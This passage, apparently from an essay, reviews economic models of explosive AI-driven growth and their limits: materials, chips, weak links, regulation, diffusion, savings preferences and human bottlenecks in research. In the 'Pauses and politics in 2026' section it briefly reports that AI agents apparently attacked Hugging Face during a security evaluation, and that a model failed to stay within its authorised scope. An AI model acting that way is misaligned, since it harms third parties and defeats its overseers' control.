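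The model also has no market. A single planner chooses investment for everyone's benefit, so the results include no prices, wages or interest rates to compare with real ones. The model can't represent a chip maker that restricts output to keep its prices high, or a laboratory that holds back a system for commercial reasons. An optional setting lowers the perceived return on research to allow for firms that capture only part of its benefits.

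Some of these omissions probably lower the growth that *GATE* predicts, while others raise it. The model leaves out AI's effect on research outside computing, which would be a major source of acceleration. According to the documentation, a version that included this effect would probably also need limits on energy, heat and raw materials. These limits would be among the most important if growth accelerated.

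*GATE* also does not distinguish between mental and manual tasks, and it calculates the number of digital workers from compute alone. Once AI can lay bricks, more chips therefore mean more bricklayers in the model, which has no equation for the machines needed to do the physical work.

### Robots that build robots

Research on an "industrial explosion" starts from those machines. Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote about the idea for Forethought in 2025. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world*, Davidson and Will MacAskill divide the process into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines copy themselves, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. They discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week and the limits natural resources would set.

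Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes a more modest assumption: full automation with no other new technology. He uses the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what about 400 industries buy from one another, and adds robots and computing in place of workers. The method is easiest to follow with a single industry. If each dollar of output uses up a in materials and d in replacing worn-out equipment, and needs b of capital, the fastest possible growth rate is

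g = (1 − a − d)/b

With a = 0.5, d = 0.1 and b = 0.5, output grows at a rate of 0.8 a year and doubles in about ten months. For hundreds of industries, a, d and b become matrices, and the growth rate comes from a dominant eigenvalue, as it does for linked fields of research.

Labour stops being a limit because machines can produce more machines. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour at $30 an hour around the clock pays for itself in about six weeks. According to *The AI industrial explosion*, even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time would be just over two years with factories running at their current hours.

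Construction delays matter more as growth gets faster. If each piece of capital waits τ years before it produces anything, the capital needed rises by a factor of e^(gτ), and the growth rate in the example above becomes the solution of g = 0.8e^(−gτ). A six-month wait lengthens the doubling time from 10 months to 14, and a two-year wait lengthens it to 22. The average wait would have to exceed four years for growth to fall below 30% a year.

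Binder's full calculation gives a doubling time of 14 months for output. It assumes average waits of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, twice the usual amount of capital for mining, and factories running about as hard as they could in a national emergency. If factories ran every hour of the week, output would double in nine months. When people consume part of the output, which Binder illustrates with a standard savings model, the 14-month doubling time rises to 2.2 years, or growth of about 38% a year.

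These figures measure physical output. Binder doesn't convert them into GDP because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse, so growth could pass 30% on his measure while official statistics showed less. The growth rates also apply to an economy already rebuilt around machinery, metals and construction. A reader who reposted an interview with him by Moorhouse (2026) thought that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the calculation assumes full automation, and most of the uncertainty is about whether and when that happens.

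### Copper, iron and oil

As an economy grows, miners have to move to poorer deposits. The cost of mining a tonne of metal is roughly inversely proportional to the ore's metal content, because miners must dig up twice as much rock if the ore holds half as much metal. Iron is plentiful, and the poorest ores in use hold about half as much metal as the richest, so *The AI industrial explosion* estimates that mining iron for an economy ten times larger would need at most 1.4 times as much capital per tonne.

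Copper is a harder case. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined, some 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and machines with present designs means mining as much again. The estimates for larger economies are:

| Size of economy | Copper content of the poorest ore needed | Capital per tonne, relative to today |
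|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.35 |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2 |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 |

At concentrations below about 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock instead of forming grains that a mill can separate, and the energy needed to extract them may jump by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

The row for a tenfold economy looks too optimistic. If copper in use has to grow in proportion to the economy, 8 billion tonnes would have to be mined in total, of which 7.2 billion are still in the ground. *The AI industrial explosion* cites estimates that only 5 to 6 billion tonnes exist in usable deposits, including undiscovered ones. An economy that large would have to use less copper per machine.

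Aluminium could replace copper for most electrical uses. An aluminium cable that carries the same current has about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area but half the weight, and motors wound with aluminium are about 30% larger. Aluminium is the most abundant metal in the Earth's crust, so the limit would be electricity for smelting rather than ore. Gold may be harder to replace in electronics. One reader of the analysis calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces.

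Binder argues that ore matters little for overall growth because mining makes up only about 1% of output. If mining costs tripled, everything else would become about 2% more expensive. This reasoning works for gradual increases, but if the cost of an essential input rose a hundredfold, it would cost as much as all other production combined. The argument therefore depends on substitutes becoming available before the richer ores run out.

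*The AI industrial explosion* estimates that quadrupling the capital stock would largely exhaust oil reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double. Running out of oil would therefore slow growth in this model but not cap it.

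Cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy, according to an interview with Binder in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*. A solar panel built to last 25 years contains material that protects it for decades. If the economy doubles every year, the panel's lifespan matters less than how soon it returns the energy used to make it. An energy system that takes a year to return that energy can't double in less than about eight months, even if all its other inputs are free.

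### Chips and electricity in the first few years

Today's economy makes far too few machine tools and robots to grow at these rates. Binder estimates that if AI that could do all human cognitive work arrived now, electricity generation would double in about four years and double again in another two. Within a few years, robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year.

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, and that humanoid output is doubling every six months. At that pace, humanoid production would pass 10 million a year in a little under five years, even though the estimate assumes ordinary human engineers and workers. But the pace would be much harder to sustain at several million robots a year, when robot makers would be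 competing with car makers for motors and batteries.

The electricity needed to run AI workers depends on how much computation each one takes. The central estimate in *The AI industrial explosion* is that one server replaces about 130 people. Replacing America's 165 million workers would then take 1.3 million servers with about 10 million chips, drawing 15 gigawatts. If each AI worker needed a hundred times as much computation, which is within the range of published estimates for the brain, the servers would draw 1,500 gigawatts, about three times the average output of all American power stations. Electricity would then become one of the first limits on growth.

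Chip prices matter in a similar way. In the simplest model by Erdil and Besiroglu, which has no technological progress at all, growth exceeds 30% a year if the hardware to replace one worker costs less than

$150,000 · s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people invest. With s = 0.2 the threshold is about $15,000, which is also their rough estimate of the actual cost. Growth in this model is proportional to s/c^0.7, where c is the cost per worker. If a rush to buy chips doubled their price, growth would fall from 30% to about 18%, and a tenfold price would bring it down to 6%. They acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the effect of demand on prices, although they also expect hardware to get much cheaper before such AI exists.

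Whether chip production can expand fast enough is disputed. In the comments on *The AI industrial explosion*, one reader suggested that doubling the output of the most advanced chips might be the main bottleneck for the whole economy. Binder replied that chips account for only a small part of the capital needed, and that a larger chip industry can make up for long lead times. He conceded that he might have missed a bottleneck hidden inside one of the larger industries in his tables. The reader answered that the outcome depends on whether far more spending can rapidly expand a very complex industry, and that the bottleneck might appear only after several doublings. Another reader saw the memory chip market as a good indication of what a sudden shortage looks like.

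Chips' small share of capital is weak evidence that they won't be a bottleneck. If every robot needs a chip and chip output can grow by only 20% a year, the number of working robots can't grow faster than that for long, however cheap chips once were. Better algorithms would help, since halving the computation each robot needs would let the same chips run twice as many robots. Older types of chip would also help. A third commenter thought that it might be hard to quickly build more of the machines that print the finest circuits, but that production of less advanced chips could expand much faster. Growth would then depend on how well the robots' AI runs on older chips and whether the electricity supply could support these less efficient chips.

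## Law, institutions and the spread of AI through the economy

Even if chips and electricity are plentiful, AI may go unused because a law reserves a job for people, a firm distrusts the system, or an organisation needs years to reorganise around it. Economic models seldom represent these obstacles separately. Most use a single number, f, for the share of tasks that people continue to do, for whatever reason.

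### When people keep a tenth of the tasks

The 100-fold rise in output that Erdil and Besiroglu calculate when people keep 10% of tasks comes from the production function

Y = A · (∫₀¹ Iᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

where Y is output, A is productivity and Iᵢ is the input to task i. It is simplest to think of the input as people's work. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, so ρ is negative whenever σ is below 1.

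Before automation, the best plan is to give every task the same input I, and output is A · I. AI then takes over a share 1 − f of the tasks and supplies unlimited input to them. An infinite number raised to a negative power is zero, so these tasks drop out of the integral and no longer hold anything back. The people who did them move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets I/f. Output becomes

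Y = A · [f · (I/f)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = A · I · f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

With f = 0.1 and ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5), the exponent is −2 and output rises 100-fold.

Only a factor of ten comes from the AI. If the displaced workers stayed idle, each remaining task would still get I, and output would rise by f^(1/ρ), or tenfold. The other factor of ten comes from having ten times as many people on the remaining tasks. The calculation therefore assumes that drivers and accountants can become nurses and judges and do those jobs as well as the people already in them. Laws that reserve a job for people often reserve it for licensed people, so the same law can both keep f high and block workers from moving into the job.

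The table shows how many times output rises in each case:

| Tasks left to people | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers don't move | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers don't move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 25% | 16 | 4 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 27 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 400 | 20 | 72 | 3.6 |

Whether growth is explosive also depends on how long the change takes. At 30% a year, output takes about 17.5 years to rise 100-fold. If the same rise took 40 years, growth would average about 12% a year.

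The last tasks to be automated add the most to growth. Suppose σ = 0.5, workers move freely and AI takes over another three percentage points of all tasks each year. Output grows by 6% in the first year and by 69% in the thirtieth, when people's share of tasks falls from 13% to 10%. Growth passes 30% only in the last four years. If a law stopped automation when people still had a quarter of the tasks, growth would peak at about 25% and then stop. In this example, reserving a quarter of all tasks for people would therefore prevent explosive growth, but reserving a tenth would not.

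Erdil and Besiroglu accept that f = 25% with σ of about 1/3 could well block explosive growth. They consider both values unfavourable, but admit that they have no good information about f and no obvious reason why it should be below 25%. Even without legal restrictions, f could stay that high if developers can't make AI systems reliable, because firms may then keep people in charge of important decisions to protect themselves.

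The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, could also be lower than the estimates Erdil and Besiroglu rely on. Those estimates, which range from 0.45 to 0.87, are for the elasticity between capital and labour in the American economy. When machines get cheaper, firms hand more tasks over to them. This raises the measured elasticity even if the tasks are no easier to substitute for one another.

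A rule that requires human supervision limits output less than one that requires human work. If checking an AI's work takes a tenth of the time the job used to take, each person can handle ten times as many cases. If this were true of all the remaining tasks, output would still be limited, but the limit would be ten times higher again.

### Weak links

Economists call tasks that limit total output "weak links". In their 2019 chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones use them to explain why two centuries of automation have not caused explosive growth. In their model, automation can continue for ever with steady growth if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. With σ = 0.5, a fraction of 1% a year gives growth of about 2%. People's share of tasks shrinks towards zero, yet in the simulation they still earn about two thirds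 of all income, because their work is essential and scarce. Machines would have to take over about 12% of the remaining tasks every year to produce growth of 30% a year.

The same reasoning applies to research. If σ is below 1 and AI automates only part of the research process, the number of human researchers eventually limits the flow of ideas, and growth rates do not explode. But if σ is exactly 1, Aghion and colleagues show that a singularity is possible with only half the tasks in production and half those in research automated, given suitable values for the other parameters. They consider σ below 1 the natural case, partly because a value above 1 would produce explosive growth without any automation.

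Their evidence for weak links includes the fact that economic growth has not accelerated since the Second World War, even though computing speeds have risen by a factor of about 10^11. Over the same period, power stations have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits further gains.

They also describe a limit that comes from how firms profit from inventions. Suppose each innovation requires one step that machines can do and another that needs human researchers. A firm pays those researchers because it expects to earn money before a better product replaces its own. If machines finish their step instantly, the next product arrives at once, the firm earns nothing, and it stops paying for human research. Growth then tapers off even though the technology works. Governments could loosen this limit by funding the research.

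Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, quantify the effect of weak links on output. Assuming σ = 0.3, they find that making all the tasks now done by software infinitely productive would raise American output by 2% or less, because software accounts for only about 2% of the economy. Doing the same for all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would raise output by a little under a fifth.

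These figures are so small partly because nobody changes jobs. Jones and Tonetti use the formula

new output/old output = [1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the affected share of the economy, and its exponent matches the case in which displaced workers don't move. Cognitive workers in this example earn half of all wages. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the number of people there would double and output would rise by about 48%. That is still far from explosive, but it is two and a half times the gain without movement.

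In Jones and Tonetti's model, ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more ideas. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across American private business, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above the old trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth reaches about 6% in 2030 and nearly 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060.

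If people permanently keep 3% of tasks rather than automating them all, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people get better at their work. But in the private-business version, this path is indistinguishable from the path to full automation for the next 75 years, so nobody could use growth figures from that period to determine whether society will keep some jobs human permanently.

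The historical estimates behind these results are less reliable than the equations. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates, a step they call "heroic". From its answers they conclude that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If tasks were actually automated half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

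The gain in output also depends on how many tasks machines already do. By their estimate, this was 81% in 2023. If machines took over all but 5% of tasks, with unlimited output on the automated tasks, free movement of workers and σ = 0.3, output would rise roughly 8.5-fold, compared with 72-fold in the table above, which starts from an economy with nothing automated. For growth to average 30% a year, the 8.5-fold rise would have to be complete in about eight years.

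Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to how seriously they take weak links. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti are willing to imagine. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues, however, that automating most tasks early isn't enough, because growth accelerates only once the vast majority of weak links are gone. The disagreement is therefore about the last 10% or 20% of tasks, which laws and institutions are also most likely to protect from automation.

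### The argument from regulation

The claim that regulation will prevent explosive growth needs five premises:

1. Governments will want to restrict AI severely.
2. They will be able to detect and stop forbidden training or use.
3. Their rules will cover nearly all of the world economy.
4. The rules will last for decades, even as AI gets cheaper to build.
5. The rules will hold growth down and not merely postpone it.

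Erdil and Besiroglu accept many of the arguments that governments would be willing to restrict AI and able to enforce the restrictions. Governments might act out of general fear of a powerful technology or concern about privacy, and a large, visible failure of an AI system could frighten people into action. Inspectors could also find large training sites, at least for a while. Copyright law gives governments another tool, since a strict reading could cut developers off from data and make AI less profitable.

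Their main reply is that they expect governments to cooperate imperfectly, because a country that holds back AI gives up enormous wealth and perhaps military superiority. Even one country that allows AI could be enough to make world growth very fast. Suppose a country that produces a quarter of world output allows AI and grows by 50% a year, while everyone else grows by 3%. World growth passes 30% in the fifth year. If that country started with only 5% of world output, this would happen in the tenth year.

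They also expect limits on training to get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. The human brain shows how far the energy and data needed could fall, since it reaches human-level performance with what is available to one person. No government can detect projects of that size without monitoring everyone.

They cite Britain's Industrial Revolution as a historical comparison. England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, but from the 1780s to the 1840s workers left anyway and people smuggled out machines and blueprints. This comparison is weaker than it looks because England was trying to keep a technology from foreigners while using it freely at home, whereas the regulation argument concerns governments that restrict use in their own countries.

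They also compare AI to nuclear weapons, and expect AI rules to resemble arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. Arms control has not stopped nuclear weapons from spreading, but only nine countries have them some eighty years after the first test, so imperfect controls can still greatly slow a technology's spread.

Under the last premise, delay can make growth faster once it comes. A law might reserve 25% of tasks for people for twenty years while AI improves enough to do most of them. If parliament then repeals the law and people's share of tasks falls to 10% within five years, output rises more than sixfold over those five years, or about 44% a year, assuming σ = 0.5 and free movement of workers.

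Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation is "unlikely" to block explosive growth. Their case is strong against limits on training but weaker against rules on who may do a job, because falling costs don't help anyone evade those rules. If the law requires a human judge, an AI's verdict has no legal force however cheap the AI becomes, and enforcing the requirement doesn't involve searching for hidden computers. But such rules can't easily prevent competition from countries without them.

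They also rate several other objections as unlikely, including unreliable AI and slow automation, but warn against treating these as independent risks, because all of them do more damage if σ is low. If σ is 0.25 instead of 0.5, regulation, distrust and slow automation all become more serious at once.

### Pauses and politics in 2026

Events in 2026 tested some of these premises. In July, OpenAI's agents probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company then paused some of its training for two weeks. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it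 would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters later reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

So visible failures can frighten people into action, as Erdil and Besiroglu thought they might. The companies gave up time and probably revenue, which shows that companies don't always follow commercial incentives in the short run. But they imposed these pauses on themselves and can end them, and the completed pauses were short. In the basic equation dA/dt = kA^r, a two-week pause every year would leave r unchanged but lower k by about 4%, moving a singularity from year 50 to year 52.

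The US government has refused to make such pauses law. On 29 September President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, and the safety accord he signed with six technology companies that day is voluntary. This fits the expectation that rivalry and economic promise will keep governments from restricting AI severely. But it is weak evidence about the coming decades, because another government or a worse accident could reverse the policy, and voters have not yet had to react to anything like explosive growth from the systems in use in 2026.

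### How quickly organisations change

Laws are only part of what slows a technology down. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and the spread of those products into everyday use, which they call diffusion. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods doesn't produce a sudden change in the economy.

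The electric motor is a good historical example of how slowly a new technology can raise productivity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, electricity did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned their buildings around the production line, and then they had to reorganise the work, give workers more autonomy and change how they hired and trained them. Firms learned how to do this by trial and error.

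Narayanan and Kapoor find that adoption lags decades behind invention in medicine and other areas where errors are dangerous. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most rely on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods can fail in ways that are hard to spot. The company Epic's tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already knew.

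Much of the knowledge in an organisation is unwritten. An AI system would have to learn it on the job, sometimes separately in each firm, and privacy rules may stop firms from pooling what their systems learn. Self-driving cars took more than two decades of this kind of learning because developers couldn't let them make mistakes freely on public roads.

Adoption figures need careful interpretation because people who have used AI don't necessarily rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*) and the economist Alex Tabarrok (*AI and Employment*) reported more recent figures from a US Census Bureau survey of firms, in which the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months.

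At that pace, the share would reach 80% in about seven years if adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve, or in nearly ten if it keeps rising by the same number of points a year. Both estimates are rough, because a half-point rounding error at either end would change them considerably. They also measure firms, not tasks, so a company that uses a chatbot to draft letters counts as much as one that has automated its warehouse. The series suggests that AI will reach most firms much sooner than electricity transformed factories, but it can't show how soon AI will do most of their work.

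Growth could be unusually fast even if AI spreads slowly. If AI took over 90% of tasks across 40 years, the 100-fold rise would average 12% a year worldwide, faster than China's growth during its long boom. With σ = 0.3, the average would be between 8% and 9%. Diffusion at this speed could keep growth below the 30% threshold, but few people would call the result normal. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that diffusion is slow but still rejects the label "normal technology", because AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

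A different objection is that a software-only explosion inside an AI laboratory wouldn't have to wait for hospitals to buy the system or factories to change their layouts. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that AI methods can advance separately from their adoption. They say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they think both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from deployment.

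The July attack on Hugging Face counts against the part about risks, since the agents did harm during an evaluation, but the part about benefits is harder to dismiss. Much better AI might spread faster, because firms could brief it like a new employee instead of rebuilding their procedures. The AI would still have to learn each firm's unwritten knowledge, and people would still have to decide to trust it. Slow diffusion is therefore a serious limit in models of the whole economy. It is a minor one in models of AI research, where it matters mainly because it limits the revenue that pays for more chips.

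### More code, but not many more programs

But laboratories do have to fit AI into their own work, and the closest large-scale evidence on how well that goes comes from software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools between 2022 and 2026 with similarly active developers in the same week one year earlier.

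They looked at three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that complete tasks alone. The table shows the combined effect of all three at successive stages of the work:

| Stage | Amount, relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
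| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, even lower than the 0.3 Jones and Tonetti assume.

A simple calculation shows the effect of such a low elasticity. Suppose writing code makes up half the cost of a release and AI makes it free and unlimited. If the people who review code get no extra help, releases rise by 26%, close to the 30% observed on GitHub. If all the programmers move into reviewing and do it equally well, releases rise to two and a half times their original number. The observed result looks more like the first case, but that may change as programmers reorganise their work or as AI tools produce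 code that needs less review.

One weakness of the study is that developers chose when to adopt the tools, and they may have done so just before a busy period. Demirer and colleagues reduce this problem by matching developers on their earlier activity and by running the same test on coding tools that don't use AI. The study also relies mostly on public projects and has little information on software that companies write for their own use, which includes most of what an AI laboratory writes. A laboratory can benefit from a better training program without a polished release, but someone or something must still check that the program works, so part of the bottleneck would remain.

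Software that reaches the public then has to find users. Demirer and colleagues examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, and found that the number of new apps has risen in most of them since mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps never attract even a modest number of users. It isn't yet possible to tell from the data whether many of the additional apps are poor or people need time to discover and adopt new ones.

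## Attention, preferences and patience as limits

People also limit growth through how much income they save, whether they believe that AI will pay off, which things they want other people to make, and how much time they spend checking what machines produce. Growth models represent the first three with a few numbers describing one representative person. They cover the last in much less detail, although software companies are already running short of people to check AI's work.

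### What patience does to growth

In *GATE*, the planner chooses investment to maximise the well-being of a representative household:

∫ e^(−(β − g_L)t) · [c^(1−η) − 1]/(1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person, g_L is population growth and β is the discount rate. β is 5% a year by default, so consumption next year counts for about 95% as much as consumption today. η sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. It also measures risk aversion. Someone with η = 2 would be indifferent between keeping their present consumption and taking a 50-50 chance of doubling it or losing a third of it. The default η is 1.45, and users can choose anything from 1 to 6.

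Savers want compensation for waiting, and also for the fact that an extra dollar will mean less to them once they are richer. In models of this type, the return they require is therefore

β + η · growth of consumption per person

With the default values, growth of 2% a year requires a return of about 8%, and growth of 30% requires about 43%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) point out that real interest rates also rise with impatience and expected growth in more elaborate theories.

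The same formula gives the growth that people will choose at a given return. As AI takes over all tasks, *GATE* approaches a state in which the return on investment stops falling as capital accumulates. If that return were 60% a year and β were 5%, consumption per person would grow as follows:

| η | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73% |
| 1.45 | 46% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 6 | 10% |

Ordinary impatience has little effect on growth. Raising β from 3% to 7%, the model's whole range, lowers growth only from 48% to 44% at the default η. But a high η can keep growth below 30%, because people who expect to be rich soon see little reason to save now. With η = 3, the return would have to be about 84% for growth to reach 30%.

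The evidence also suggests that η changes with income. *GATE* cites a review of studies in which the American average corresponds to an η of about 1.7 and people in richer countries have lower values. According to the *GATE* documentation, the result implies that doubling income per head raises 1/η by about 0.13. If that held over time, a tenfold rise in income would lower η from 1.7 to about 1, and people's preferences would limit growth less as they got richer. This is a large extrapolation from a comparison between countries. *GATE* uses the finding to justify a somewhat lower η, but keeps it constant however rich people become.

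Fear can have the same effect as impatience. Chow and colleagues note that people who expect humanity to go extinct next year have no reason to save. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would add about five points to β and lower growth in the example modestly, from 46% to 41%. *GATE* does not link people's fear of AI to their discount rate.

### Hanson's slow and fast modes

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, made patience the main reason why the world economy grows slowly. His model has four equations:

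r = p + a·g

R = R(s)

r = i·R

g + n = s·R

The first equation is the same savings rule, with p for the discount rate, a for risk aversion, g for growth per person and r for the market return. R, which depends on technology, is the total return on the worst project that anyone funds when a share s of capital goes into making more capital. Investors keep only a fraction i of that return, because others can copy what they learn. In the last equation, total growth, including population growth n, equals the share reinvested times its return.

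Hanson sets a = 1 and p = 3%, and population was growing by 1.4% a year when he wrote. Combining the equations then gives

g + n = (p − n) · s/(i − s)

(Hanson prints the right-hand side as growth per person, but his own equations make it total growth.) Growth becomes infinite as s approaches i, so what matters is how close savings are to that level:

| s as a share of i | Total growth a year | Market return |
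|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 68% (1995) | 3.4% | 5% |
| 90% | 14% | 16% |
| 95% | 30% | 32% |
| 99% | 158% | 160% |

In the slow mode, better technology mainly leads people to save more. Hanson estimates that s/i rose from 13% in 1750 to 68% in 1995, while the market return rose only from 3% to 5%. Once savings can't rise much further, the economy enters the fast mode, in which better technology raises returns and growth instead.

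A few spectacular inventions can't speed up the whole economy, because investors race to exploit them. Hardly anyone holds long-term rights to a type of project, so somebody starts each one as soon as it promises the ordinary market return, even if it would pay far more later. This race uses up the excess profit. To speed up the whole economy, a technology has to improve the worst project that still gets funding, which means improving almost every kind of capital. AI that only wrote software wouldn't do that, but AI that could do all human work might, since nearly every project needs labour.

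Hanson extended the historical trend and found that savings would reach their limit around 2150. The trend is based on four dates, and he warns that his growth figure for 1750 is very crude.

He also assumes that investors will keep the preferences evolution gave them. A child shares half a parent's genes and arrives about a generation later, so natural selection should favour parents who value resources half as much if they come a generation later, or about 3% less for each year of delay. But investors can become more patient on average without any individual changing. Suppose patient investors own a tenth of all wealth and increase it by 40% a year, while everyone else's grows by 5%. The patient group owns most of the wealth by the eighth year. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that AI could concentrate wealth among people who save a lot, but also that the prospect of future riches could make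 people save less. A model with one representative person can't show wealth moving between groups.

### Investors who doubt how far AI will go

In the basic version of *GATE*, the planner knows from the start how much computation it takes to automate every task. An optional add-on makes the planner uncertain about this. The user specifies several curves that relate training computation to the share of tasks AI can do, and gives each a probability. The curves are identical at first, but all except one level off before 100%. When AI passes the point at which a curve should have levelled off, the planner discards that curve and scales up the probabilities of the others.

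Suppose the planner gives a 50% chance to a curve that stops at 40% of tasks, a 30% chance to one that stops at 70%, and a 20% chance to full automation. Once AI passes 40% of tasks, the chance of full automation doubles to 40%, and once it passes 70% of tasks, full automation is certain.

Investment can therefore arrive in jumps. Take an investor with the default η of 1.45 who can buy chips that triple in value if AI gets past 70% of tasks and become worthless if it doesn't. At a 20% chance of success, she buys none. At 40%, the chips offer an average profit of 20%, but she still puts only about 7% of her wealth into them because she dislikes the risk. At 100%, she puts in everything. (This is a simplified illustration and not a run of *GATE*.)

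The add-on includes a rule for how beliefs change, but there is no such rule for patience. The true curve in *GATE* always reaches full automation, so pessimists eventually turn out to be wrong, and their doubt can delay growth but not prevent it. The add-on can't represent investors who expect too much of AI, build too many data centres and pull out after a disappointment. Because there is only one planner, the model also leaves out disagreement and panic.

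### Things people want other people to make

Even if AI could do every job, customers might still want a human therapist or teacher, just as they pay to watch human chess players. Erdil and Besiroglu model this preference with a share f of goods that people value only if humans make them, and an elasticity of substitution σ between goods. If prices reflect what people value, measured output grows in step with people's satisfaction, so the formula for unautomated tasks also applies to these goods.

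They consider an f of 5% to 10% and a σ of 0.7 realistic. With those values, automating everything else would multiply output by about 2,200 to 22,000. In their pessimistic case, with f at 25% and σ at one third, output would rise eightfold. Growth would still average 30% a year if that rise took less than eight years. They therefore judge it "very unlikely" that this preference would block explosive growth.

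These numbers are judgements, and the eightfold rise again assumes that displaced workers do the remaining jobs as well as the people already in them. That may be true of waiters, but audiences won't pay as much to watch newly trained chess players as they do to watch the world's best. If nobody could move into the remaining jobs, output in the pessimistic case would only double. Even then, it would rise more than 200-fold with f at 10% and σ at 0.7.

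Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that world output has probably grown by three to four orders of magnitude since the Industrial Revolution, partly through automation, so anyone who had expected a taste for human work to stop growth would have been wrong. Their figure looks too high, since Hanson's historical growth rates imply a roughly hundredfold rise between 1750 and 1995. A rise of that size still supports a weaker form of the argument, but it is much smaller than the growth they predict from AI.

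They also reply that energy use, chip production and military strength could all grow explosively while people's tastes held back measured output. They add that AI systems might come to own property and buy things, and may not care whether a human made what they buy. They also argue that the preference for human-made goods has little effect on AI research, because a training program can be useful to a laboratory even if no person wrote it.

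*GATE* models neither preferences between goods nor the choice between income and leisure. The choice between income and leisure could matter if humans still do some tasks. When AI supplies unlimited input to all the other tasks, output is proportional to the remaining human work, so if people became many times richer and chose to work half as many hours, output would halve.

### When people are the slowest part of research

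Someone has to set goals, check results and decide what to do next. Suppose this work takes up 10% of a research cycle and people do it no faster than before, while AI does the other 90% fifty times as fast. The cycle then takes

0.10 + 0.90/50 = 0.118

of its former length, so research runs about 8.5 times as fast. Infinitely fast AI couldn't raise this above 10. The table applies the same calculation, Amdahl's law, to other human shares:

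| Human share of the original cycle | AI 10 times as fast | AI 50 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 34 | 91 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
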